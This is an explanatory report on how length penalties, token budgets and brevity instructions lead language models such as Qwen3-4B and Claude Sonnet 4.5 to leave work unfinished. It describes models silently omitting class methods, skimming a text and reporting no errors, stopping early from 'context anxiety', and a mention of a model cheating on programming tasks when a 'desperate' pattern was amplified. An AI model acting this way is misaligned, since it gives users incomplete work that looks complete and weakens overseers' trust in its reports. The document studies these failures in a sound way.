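The reward comes from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), as do the roughly 2,400 mathematics problems. For each problem the model makes eight attempts, and each attempt of $n$ tokens earns

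$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{n - \mu}{s}.$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The lengths of the correct attempts at the same problem have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so $z$ measures how an attempt's length compares with them. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns $z$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both the chain of thought and the answer count towards $n$.

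Suppose three of the eight attempts are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The mean length of the correct attempts is 2,000 tokens, and the standard deviation is about 816. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other seven, and the last column gives the difference.

| Attempt | $z$ | $\sigma(z)$ | Reward | Compared with the other seven |
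|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | −1.22 | 0.23 | 0.91 | +0.70 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.57 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.69 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, any length | – | – | 0 | −0.34 |

Training makes all three correct attempts more likely, especially the shortest. A wrong answer gains nothing from being short. If all eight attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so training makes the longest ones less likely even though they are correct.

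On such a problem, GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards would magnify even a tiny length penalty, so Arora and Zanette leave out the division. When they tried including it with $\alpha$ at only 0.05, answers quickly got shorter and accuracy on the training problems dropped sharply. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B also left out the division.

Limiting the penalty to correct answers seems to keep training stable. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites earlier experimental evidence for this and calls it an open question why such rewards resist collapse.

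### How a shortcut can pay when errors score zero

Under this reward, a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one, but a model may still learn to trade accuracy for brevity. Arora and Zanette prove that accuracy wouldn't suffer if a model could set the probability of every possible answer to every problem separately. Such a model would do best by always giving the shortest correct answer.

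A real model has to choose a method before it knows whether the method will work. If a shortcut earns 0.91 when it succeeds and a thorough method earns 0.69, the shortcut has the higher average reward as long as it succeeds at least 76% as often. With success rates of 84% for the shortcut and 94% for the thorough method, the average rewards are 0.76 and 0.65, so training would favour the shortcut even though it makes more mistakes.

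Accuracy did fall as the penalty rose in Arora and Zanette's own experiments. They trained the same two DeepSeek models that DLER later used. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, a set of harder ones:

| Training | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,547 | 92.0% | 4,086 | 93.2% |
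| $\alpha = 0$ | 1,271 | 92.6% | 3,416 | 92.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 528 | 90.3% | 2,568 | 91.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 263 | 87.2% | 2,121 | 89.1% |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 133 | 83.6% | 1,678 | 84.4% |

The row for $\alpha = 0$ shows that training on mathematics without a penalty did little harm. (The shorter answers in that row came from a quirk in the training software and disappeared when the researchers corrected it.) At $\alpha = 0.4$, the model lost eight or nine points on each test. This drop would be expected if the model had learned methods that use fewer tokens but are less reliable, although training could also have cut useful reasoning less selectively.

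The penalty shortened responses most on easy problems. The strongest penalty removed 91% of the tokens on GSM8K, 59% on MATH500 and 31% on AIME. Arora and Zanette suggest that the model had been using more unnecessary tokens on easy problems, where the correct attempts also varied more in length. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page that covered apples, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. The penalised model wrote a few sentences, some of them repeated.

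### The missing methods

The refactoring test used tasks from Aider's benchmark, in which a model turns one method of a class into a standalone function. Aider's own tests asked for edits to a file, so a model could skip the unchanged parts. The researchers instead asked Qwen3-4B for the full working code, so it had to copy those parts, and they made up much of the output.

They compared three versions of the model, with 50 attempts per task:

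- the original Qwen3-4B;
- a version with 100 steps of training on mathematics and no length penalty;
- a version with 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ and then 60 more at $\alpha = 0.6$, the most heavily compressed model they had.

The penalised model did much worse on two tasks, "diffsettings" and "config". It wrote the new function correctly and then began to copy out the class, but often stopped when it reached the place where the old method had been. The class's methods after that point appeared in the output far less often than those before it.

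Suppose a user asks the model to move the third of a class's six methods out of the class. The model writes the third method as a function, copies the first and second into the class, and ends its answer without the fourth, fifth and sixth. Someone who pasted this over the old class would lose those three methods, which had nothing to do with the request, and any code that called them would break. The answer would also fail Aider's original check, because the class shrinks too much.

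In both tasks, none of the methods later in the class called the method that moved, so none needed a change. When the researchers reordered the classes so that at least one later method needed a change, performance recovered completely.

The penalised model wrote out the whole class when it still had an edit to make further down. If it had lost the ability to copy long code or had run into an output limit, it should have failed on these reordered classes too. It seems to have stopped writing once it had no more changes to make.

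This reading is uncertain because the reordering changed both the order of the methods and the position of the last edit. A cleaner test would put the last edit in the middle of a long class. If the model stops when the changes are done, it should copy the class through that edit and leave out the rest. A second control would shuffle the methods without putting an edit near the end. The omissions should remain if this reading is right.

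The researchers call this a nuanced form of laziness, since the model makes every critical change and drops only text that the user already has. That describes the omission fairly, but the request was for the full code. The omission does no harm if the user copies the new function by hand, but a program that writes the reply straight to disk will delete working code.

### Whether the penalty was the cause

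Most of the evidence on truncated work lacks a comparison model trained without the penalty. This experiment has one, and it makes mathematics training itself an unlikely cause, because the comparison model also had 100 steps of that training. But the penalised model had 160 steps in all. Sixty extra steps of mathematics training probably don't teach a model to stop halfway through a class, but the experiment doesn't rule that out.

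The kind of code the model left out also fits length pressure. It omitted long methods that it only had to copy, but it completed the harder part, which was moving the method. If the model had lacked ability, it would have copied the long methods and failed at the move.

The researchers ran the refactoring tasks on only one penalised version of the model, the most extreme one, so the test doesn't show whether a stronger penalty leads to more omissions. Across the project, the most they could shorten the model's output was to about 15% of its original length. A developer who trims reasoning by a third might see much less of this behaviour, or none.

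The most likely explanation for the habit carrying over from mathematics to code is that the training grader scored only the final answer. Everything else in the output, including any explanation to the reader, used tokens without raising the score unless it helped the model reach the right answer. A model trained this way could learn a general rule, such as stopping once the decisive part is done. That rule works in a mathematics problem, where nothing after that point affects the score, but it leaves code out when a class has three more methods to copy. The experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't test it against others. For example, the model may have become less likely to write any long answer, and a pending edit may have been enough to overcome this.

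Commercial developers also train models on code, often with tests that fail when a method is missing. That training could correct the habit of leaving out code before a model reaches users. Qwen3-4B had no such training after the penalty, so the result is best read as showing what a length penalty can do when nothing else in training counteracts it.

The penalised Qwen3-4B's omissions also differ from GPT-4 Turbo's on Aider's tasks. GPT-4 Turbo skipped the body of the moved method, while Qwen3-4B wrote the method and left out the surrounding code. Both saved tokens on copying, but a rule of stopping once the changes are complete would not produce GPT-4 Turbo's empty function. Despite this difference, the experiment makes a length penalty a somewhat more plausible cause of GPT-4 Turbo's placeholders, because a penalty led to missing code in a controlled comparison.

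### The spelling check

The second task was proofreading. The researchers gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single spelling mistake, "independant", and asked how many errors it contained. The original Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 94% of its attempts by reciting the text and checking each word. After 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$, the model answered correctly in 84%.

In half of its wrong answers, the penalised model went through the text by paragraph instead of by word, which took far fewer tokens, and found no errors. Over about 100 attempts, this shortcut produced roughly eight wrong answers, while the total number of wrong answers rose by ten. If the original model never did this, the shortcut accounts for most of the increase.

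The model made this choice at the start of its reasoning, before it had written anything long. The penalty had changed how the model planned the task, a larger effect than trimming words from each sentence. When the researchers told the model to work step by step, it went back to checking every word, so it could still use the thorough method.

This failure is worse for a user than the missing methods. A user who gets back half a class can see that it is short, but a report that a text has no spelling errors looks complete even when the model skimmed the text instead of checking it carefully.

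The statistical evidence is weaker than for the refactoring. The researchers put the gap between 94% and 84% at about 2.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 45. They chose this task for close study because they expected a penalty to encourage shortcuts, and a couple of hand-picked tasks can't show how widespread the effect is. The comparison is also with the original model rather than the version trained without a penalty, so some of the change could come from the mathematics training.

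Arora and Zanette found a related change by counting keywords in their model's answers to MATH500. Phrases such as "check" or "verify" fell from an average of 4.6 per answer before training to 1.2 after training at $\alpha = 0.4$. Keywords that signal backtracking, such as "wait", fell from 19.1 to 6.4, and those that signal exploring another approach fell from 6.3 to 2.1.

Shorter answers contain fewer phrases of every kind, so the raw counts exaggerate the change. Dividing by average answer length gives about 1.1 verification phrases per 1,000 tokens before training and 0.7 after, a drop of nearly 40%. By the same measure, backtracking and exploration each fell by a little under 20%. The model therefore cut checking proportionally more than it cut length. In mathematics, a check that only confirms a correct answer uses tokens without increasing the reward, and a penalty that applies only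 to correct answers especially discourages such checks.

### Whether the reasoning gave the omission away

Reading the chain of thought would have helped a developer catch the truncated work in the spelling task, because the model wrote down its plan to go by paragraph. In the refactoring tasks, the model never wrote that it had decided to stop early. When the researchers had a language model read the reasoning and judge whether the answer would leave out methods, it couldn't tell.

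If the model had chosen to save effort by not copying three more methods, its reasoning would be a natural place for that choice to appear, but it doesn't appear there. This proves little, since models don't write down everything that affects their answers. Still, the absence fits a learned tendency to end the text at a certain point at least as well as it fits a deliberate saving of effort.

On a different test, the same kind of training appeared to make reasoning more open, but the two groups of researchers disagree on this point. The test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. When the model switches to the hinted answer, its reasoning counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and found them in the reasoning in 62% of these cases before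 training, and in 48% to 58% after training with a penalty.

The Qwen3-4B researchers repeated the keyword-style measurement on the same models and got mostly matching figures. They then used a stricter measure, in which a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Mentioning the professor and then claiming to work independently no longer counted. Faithfulness by this measure rose with the strength of the penalty, both in Arora and Zanette's models and in two that the researchers had trained themselves. The rates also changed considerably depending on where the hint appeared in the prompt.

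Most of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as faithful, and the stricter measure seems closer to what a reader of the reasoning wants to know. Even so, the penalised Qwen3-4B became more open about hints but still didn't mention the code it was going to leave out.

### Where the penalty changed little

The researchers also looked for problems in ordinary conversation and found almost none. They took 100 requests from WildBench, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots, and had a language model compare a penalised version's answers with those of the version trained without a penalty. The comparison covered answers that gave the user too little information, confident falsehoods, confusion and rude tone, and the two versions were very similar on all four.

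This is evidence against the idea that a length penalty makes a model's answers less complete in general, but it has two weaknesses. The test used the more mildly penalised model, trained for 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$, rather than the one that dropped methods. And 100 requests are too few to reveal an omission that affects only a small share of answers, or only those with a lot of copying.

On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, three penalised models gave curt refusals more often and explained their refusals less often, while the overall refusal rate changed only slightly. An explanation is another kind of text that a mathematics grader never rewards, so leaving it out looks like a milder form of the same habit.

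Accuracy on competition mathematics also held up, but the researchers ran each of the 30 AIME problems only once at each stage of training, so a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

A stronger test would need larger models, many more tasks and penalties of several strengths. Work by Nohara and colleagues offers a starting point. They trained three small models using this penalty and others, and found that accuracy peaks at a medium length of reasoning. One of the models was Qwen3-4B-Base, the pretrained version of the model that dropped the methods. They measured length and accuracy, but not omissions. Running the refactoring tasks on a similar series of models would show whether missing code increases steadily with the penalty or appears only when the compression is extreme.

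## Models that are told how many tokens they have left

Developers can also push a model to use fewer tokens without retraining it, by stating in its input how many it may use or has left. The model can then plan around the limit, but it may also cut the work down to fit. Outsiders can test whether it does this by changing the number.

### OpenAI's written rules on length

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27 version has a rule headed "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which gives reasons for both longer and shorter answers. Models should be thorough, do laborious tasks without complaint, and prefer something usable at once, such as runnable code, to something the user has to finish. But redundant text wastes the user's time and the developer's money, and an answer that reaches a hard limit is cut off before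 it is complete.

The rule is a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document, so even the context of a conversation can override it. By default, the model should still comply with requests "even if they require a long response". In one example, a user asks for a list of every week between November 27, 2023 and May 4, 2024. The full list has 23 lines, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model gives only the number of weeks. A list that short fits within almost any limit, which suggests that OpenAI also wanted to prevent models from refusing tedious work when length wasn't the problem.

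In one document, OpenAI says it will tell the model when a developer sets max_tokens, the output cap, to a non-default value, so that the model can adjust its answer. OpenAI also says there that it is still building support for this, so the document doesn't show which models received the number.

In another example, the cap is 1,024 tokens, and the user wants every variable renamed from camelCase to snake_case (fileName would become file_name) in a Python file that is longer than the cap. OpenAI gives one correct answer and three that violate the rule.

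| Answer | OpenAI's verdict | Form of truncated work |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the limit, writes the first part in full and offers to continue | Correct | Offer to do only part |
| Writes until the text breaks off | Violation | Hard cut-off |
| Calls the output too long and does nothing | Violation | Refusal |
| Shows the general pattern and abbreviates the rest for the user to fill in | Violation | Elision |

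The abbreviated file resembles what GPT-4 Turbo's users had complained about, and OpenAI rules it out even when the whole file can't fit. The correct answer is also incomplete until the user asks for the rest, but the part it delivers needs no changes and the user knows more is coming. This only works if somebody is there to type "continue". A program that saves each reply to disk would save the first part as if it were the whole file.

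OpenAI also tells models not to repeat substantial parts of the user's request. If a user pastes in 300 lines of code and wants one function changed, a literal reading of this instruction favours leaving out the 280 unchanged lines, while the preference for immediately usable code favours including them. OpenAI's example is repeated installation steps, so it probably didn't have unchanged code in mind. Still, a rater comparing a full file with one that omits the unchanged lines could find support for either choice.

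Training on such examples might also lead a model to write that it is near a limit when it is not. o1-mini's partial answers in the LIFEBENCH tests are much like the one OpenAI marks as correct under a cap of 1,024 tokens. If raters rewarded such answers, the model could have learned the wording without learning when it applies, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

### What the rules reveal about training

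The first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, already contained the length rule. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the draft as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF. According to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, data labelers were to use it when creating training data, but nobody had yet used it in that form. OpenAI had based parts of it on existing internal documents, so GPT-4 Turbo's raters may have worked from similar instructions, but the draft doesn't establish that they did.

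OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance for models without hidden reasoning. The notes list no change to the length rule in either revision.

A written rule is weak evidence of what a model learned. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". Training may lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and a model may apply what it learned in unintended ways.

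OpenAI measured how closely its models follow its Model Spec overall in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), using 596 prompts that covered 225 points in the document. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which may have helped its own score. Each point had only two or three short prompts on average, and the length rule has no separate score. Overall compliance has improved since GPT-4o, but these results can't show how often a model abbreviates a long file.

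### Context awareness in Claude

Anthropic gives some of its models a running count of the tokens left in the context window. It calls this context awareness and introduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have it too.

According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's service inserts a tag with the total token budget at the start of a conversation. The budget is 1 million tokens for models with the larger context window and 200,000 for the others. After each tool call, the service adds a line with the number of tokens used and remaining, for example 35,000 used and 965,000 remaining.

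These models get a count of their remaining tokens so that they don't stop early. Anthropic trains them to use the count precisely, "persisting in the task until the very end" instead of guessing how much room remains. It compares a model without the count to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock.

Updates on the remaining budget arrive only after tool calls, so a model writing a very long file in one reply has to estimate how many tokens it has used since the last update. Reading also uses up the budget. An agent that loads 150,000 tokens of source code into a 200,000-token window has a quarter of its budget left when it starts writing.

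### Cognition's "context anxiety"

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested Sonnet 4.5 for several days before its release and found that the model sometimes stopped early. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported a 12% gain in Devin's end-to-end test scores and new behaviour that had forced Cognition to rethink how Devin works.

Cognition described that behaviour in a longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, quotes the post's main findings. As Sonnet 4.5 approached its context limit, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room, which Cognition called "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

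Cognition fixed the problem by switching on a test version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens, while limiting Devin to 200,000. The model went back to working normally and stopped taking shortcuts.

Suppose Devin has used 150,000 tokens. With the ordinary window, the model has 50,000 left. With the larger window it appears to have 850,000, but it still has only 50,000 because Devin will stop it at 200,000. If the model underestimates what is left by half, it will act as though it had 25,000 tokens in the ordinary window and 425,000 in the larger one. The remedy can therefore work without making the estimates more accurate.

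This is strong evidence that the shortcuts were caused by how much room Devin appeared to have, because Cognition changed that amount while keeping the room actually available the same. The result also counts against explaining the shortcuts by a general decline in performance as the context fills up, which Anthropic's documentation calls context rot. That decline should be the same at 150,000 tokens under either setting.

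The evidence would be stronger if Nolan had said how many runs there were and how many tasks were left unfinished. The larger window was also a separate beta mode, so something else about the service may have changed with it. A fuller test would run the same long tasks in both modes, stop both at 200,000 tokens, and count what was missing from each result.

It is also unclear why Sonnet 4.5 misjudged a number that Anthropic gives it. The model might have made the wrong estimates between updates to that number, or it might have learned to allow a large margin for error.

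Cognition's result is much weaker evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 acquired the habit. Reinforcement learning could have taught it if rollouts that ran out of space failed, as they do under a token cap, because wrapping up early would then have earned more reward. Pretraining could have taught it through descriptions of people rushing to finish. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), a social media thread about Cognition's post, suggests that the model learned to summarise by training in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code frees up space by summarising old parts of a conversation (compaction), so an agent there would benefit from keeping good notes as the context window fills.

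All of these histories predict that a larger apparent window would reduce the shortcuts, so Cognition's remedy doesn't show which is correct. Anthropic's description of the training doesn't either, since the company wanted the model to carry on to the end, and any training that produced early stops presumably did so by accident. Distinguishing between the histories would require Anthropic's training records or a second version of the model trained without the token count.

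The remedy has a drawback, because the model can no longer tell from the count when it is near the real limit. Devin itself has to summarise the conversation before it reaches 200,000 tokens, or the work will stop without preparation. Cognition wrote that planning a token budget now includes knowing when the model will summarise by itself and when Devin has to intervene.

### Task budgets

In 2026, Anthropic began letting developers state how many tokens they want a model to use on a whole task, separately from the technical limit of the context window. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this as a test feature for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The budget covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and written output. Only the model can see the countdown that the service adds to the conversation.

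The budget is a soft limit, which Claude may exceed if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing. The hard limit is max_tokens, which applies separately to each request, while one budget can cover many requests. In Anthropic's sample code, a task has a budget of 64,000 tokens and each request has a cap of 128,000. The model could therefore run well past its budget in a single request, so if it stops near 64,000 tokens, it is responding to the countdown.

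Anthropic warns that Claude may decline a task, reduce its scope aggressively or stop early with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small. Anthropic's example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the service accepts, for a coding task that would take several hours. Developers who see unexpected refusals or early stops after setting a budget should raise the budget before they change anything else.

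This warning from Anthropic, which can observe its own models closely, is direct evidence that pressing a model to be brief during use can make it leave work unfinished. It also implies that the behaviour depends on how far the budget falls short of what the task needs. But Anthropic publishes no rates, so the warning doesn't show how much work Claude omits when a budget is, say, 10% too small.

Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by running typical tasks without one and recording how many tokens each task uses. It suggests starting with an amount that would cover 99% of those tasks and then adjusting it. A developer who chose the median instead would give half the tasks fewer tokens than they normally use. Claude could save some of the difference by reasoning less, as it naturally does when the budget runs down, but that may not be enough on a task that consists mostly of long files.

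### How double counting makes a model finish too soon

A developer can shrink the budget by accident. In a typical agent, the developer's program resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, along with the latest tool result. Anthropic's service counts each token only once, however many times the program sends it.

The program can also send a value called "remaining", which sets how much of the budget is left. It is meant for conversations that the program has shortened by compaction, because the service then has no record of how many tokens the model used earlier. If the program sends the full history and also keeps lowering "remaining", the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up early.

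In Anthropic's example of correct counting, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks code for security problems. The last column below shows the count with the error, assuming that the program lowers "remaining" by all the tokens spent on earlier turns and the service then subtracts them again.

| Turn | New tokens | Correct amount left | Amount left with double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
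| 1: reasoning and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 2: tool result, reasoning and another call | 6,800 | 88,200 | 83,200 |
| 3: tool result and final report | 7,200 | 81,000 | 69,200 |

After three turns the agent has used 19,000 tokens, but the countdown shows 30,800 used. In a longer task, the countdown would reach zero when the agent had used only a little over half its budget.

The error is worse if the program works out its spending from the size of everything it sends. Suppose each turn adds $a$ tokens to the conversation. After $k$ turns the agent has used $ak$ tokens, but a program that counts the whole conversation again on each turn will record

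$$a + 2a + \dots + ka = \frac{a\,k(k+1)}{2}.$$

With 5,000 tokens per turn, a budget of 100,000 should last 20 turns. This program's total exceeds 100,000 on the sixth turn, when the agent has used only 30,000. If the program uses that total to set "remaining", the model may abandon a task with 70,000 tokens left.

The resulting early stop would look like laziness, and the developer would have trouble finding the cause because Anthropic's responses don't include the countdown the model saw. It is safest to set the budget once and include "remaining" only if the program has shortened the conversation. Leaving it out after the conversation is shortened causes the opposite error, because the countdown restarts from the full budget.

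### Changing the stated budget but not the real room

The cleanest way to study the effect of a stated budget is to change the number in the prompt while keeping the real limit fixed. *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?* (2026) did this with Sonnet 4.5, using 250 calls across five tasks and seven conditions. One task was to rename two functions across 13 files and change how one of them takes its inputs. Missing a single file counted as a failure.

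In one condition, the prompt gave Claude a budget of about 500 tokens for its response and an instruction to be efficient, but nothing enforced the budget. In another, the software cut answers off at 250 tokens, with no mention of the limit in the prompt. Each condition had ten runs per task.

| Condition | Correct answers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Room for 8,000 tokens, no budget mentioned | 100% | – |
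| Budget of 500 tokens stated but not enforced | 100% | 35% less planning relative to code |
| Cap of 250 tokens enforced but not stated | 56% | 82% of answers cut off |

The stated budget made the model plan less in a task that asked for a written plan before the code, but it caused no measured omissions. When the cap was unannounced, the model mostly wrote answers of normal length, and the software cut them off.

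The accuracy figure for the capped answers is probably too high. An answer counted as correct if a program found the required patterns in it, even if the text broke off later. Since 82% of the answers were cut off and 56% counted as correct, at least 38% were cut off and still counted as correct. Some of these presumably contained the finished work and lacked only an explanation, but others may just have contained the right keywords.

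The write-up presents the failures as possible signs of desperation. It was inspired by Anthropic research published in April 2026, which found a pattern of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers labelled "desperate". The pattern appeared when the model recognised that it was using up its token budget. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the model took more shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks.

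The experiment gives little support to that explanation. The capped answers failed most often, but the model had no information about the cap, so awareness of a limit can't have caused those failures. When the prompt did state a small budget, every answer was correct. A nearly full context didn't cause errors either. The model got every task right after about 150,000 tokens of unrelated text, although it planned less there too.

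These results don't contradict Anthropic's warning about small budgets, because the tasks were short. A budget of 500 tokens may have been nearly enough for some of them, and Claude may have exceeded it on the others. The results also don't rule out occasional omissions. With ten successes in ten attempts at the 13-file task, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%. The prompt that stated the budget also asked Claude to be efficient, so the plans may have been shorter because of that request and not because of the budget.

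In a more informative test, researchers would request a file of about 9,000 tokens, leave room for 64,000, and state a budget of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000. If the budget causes omissions, the model should start leaving out functions somewhere below 10,000 and leave out more as the budget shrinks. Requesting efficiency without stating a budget would isolate the effect of that request. The researchers would also need to record whether each answer mentioned what it had left out, because an openly partial answer may be what the developer wanted.

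### When stopping early is the right response

A budget is an instruction from whoever pays for the tokens. If a developer allows 50,000 tokens for a task that needs 200,000, the model can't finish within the budget. If it stops and lists what is missing, a person can decide whether the rest is worth paying for. OpenAI's general rule for such conflicts is that a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the others.

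In the tests with chains of large programming requests, some agents stopped with plenty of time or tokens left. Reporting honestly that the work is unfinished doesn't justify stopping that early. Sonnet 4.5's early stops in Devin have a similar problem. A summary of unfinished work is useful when a model is near a real limit, but if the model underestimates how many tokens it has left, it stops when it could have continued working.

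The value of a partial result depends on the task. If an agent has to review 40 files for security problems and the budget covers 25, a report on those 25 is useful as long as it names the other 15. If the agent has to rename a function across 13 files, stopping after seven leaves a program that won't run. It should finish the rename, even if it slightly exceeds a soft budget, and leave out something separate, such as new tests. If a hard limit prevents it from finishing, it would do better to undo the changes or not to start.

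For a task that can't be divided, refusing at the start can therefore be better than a partial attempt, because the developer learns that the budget is too small before the model has used much of it. Refusing would be a poor response to the security review, where even a small budget could allow some useful work.

The person who receives the partial work often didn't set the budget and can't see it. A user of a company's coding assistant may know only that it reviewed 25 files and stopped. If the reply gives the budget as the reason, the user can ask the company for a larger one. Otherwise, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped because of the budget or because the model tends to stop early.

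## Serving cost and delay: Claude Code in spring 2026

Companies that serve language models have reason to keep output short, because long answers cost more to produce and make users wait longer. In spring 2026, Anthropic made several changes to its coding agent Claude Code with cost and delay in mind. After users had complained for weeks that the agent had become worse, the company published a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

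### What a long answer costs

A model can process all of a prompt's tokens at once because they are already there. It writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. A long answer therefore takes many more passes through the model than a short one. While the model is writing, the answer also takes up memory that could serve other users.

Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens on the four models compared here. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI charges $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic charges double to run Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast, and half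 price for bulk requests that don't need an immediate answer.

In the earlier example, a user wants one 20-line function changed in a 300-line file of about 3,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 can return the whole file, or it can write an edit of about 400 tokens, with the 20 old lines and the 20 new ones, for software to apply. The times below assume 52.8 tokens per second, the speed that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives for Claude Opus 5.

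| | Whole file | Short edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 3,000 input tokens | 2.4 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Output tokens | 3,000 | 400 |
| Cost of output | 12.0 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Total cost | 14.4 cents | 4.0 cents |
| Time to write the answer | 57 seconds | 8 seconds |

Over a million such requests, writing a short edit instead of the whole file saves $104,000, and the edit leaves nothing out. An elided answer of 210 tokens would save less than a cent more per request, so cost is a poor reason to elide when software can apply the edit. In a plain chat window, the user may have to choose between the whole file and the elided one, in which case eliding saves about 11 cents.

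### Lower effort and a word limit

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Pressure for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | On reasoning |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | None |
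| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | On messages to the user |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max, and defaults to high. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same five and defaults to medium, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

Claude Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February with effort set to high. For some users, it occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks with much less delay, and it made usage limits last longer. Anthropic made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 it reversed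 the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

A lower effort setting shortens the model's reasoning but doesn't directly reduce the amount of code it writes. It could still lead to unfinished work, because an agent that reasons less may not notice how much is left to do. Anthropic published no count of unfinished tasks under either setting, so we can't tell from its account whether that happened.

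Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limits on April 20.

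This comes close to the ideal test of pressure at the time of use, because the engineers could compare the same model with and without one instruction. But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic doesn't explain what the evaluation contained, whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points, or how much scores vary between runs. It was also one evaluation out of an unstated number, so the result may be partly due to chance, although a drop in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic describes the harm as lower coding quality, which could mean code that was complete but wrong as well as code that was missing.

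Read literally, the limits didn't apply to code, because Claude Code writes files through tool calls and the 25-word limit covered only the text between them. Agents often use that text to note what they have found and what they still have to do, so shortening it may have removed useful working notes. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* offered a similar explanation, that when the model doesn't narrate its checks, it skips the step that would expose a mistake.

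The same user said brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after April 20. InfoQ treats the user's workaround, which improved the output, as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But this is one person's experience, and the wording the user objected to, such as "short and concise", differs from the line Anthropic removed. Claude Code's prompt may have contained more than one request to be brief.

### The bug that deleted earlier reasoning

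Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to it on later turns. It resends the conversation each time it calls the model. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, Anthropic stores the processed version and charges less to reuse it, a tenth of the input price on most of its models. The stored version expires after a period of inactivity.

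Resuming an old session can therefore be expensive. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user who returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens. At $5 per million input tokens, processing it again costs at least $4.50, compared with 45 cents to read it from storage. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so there would be less to process.

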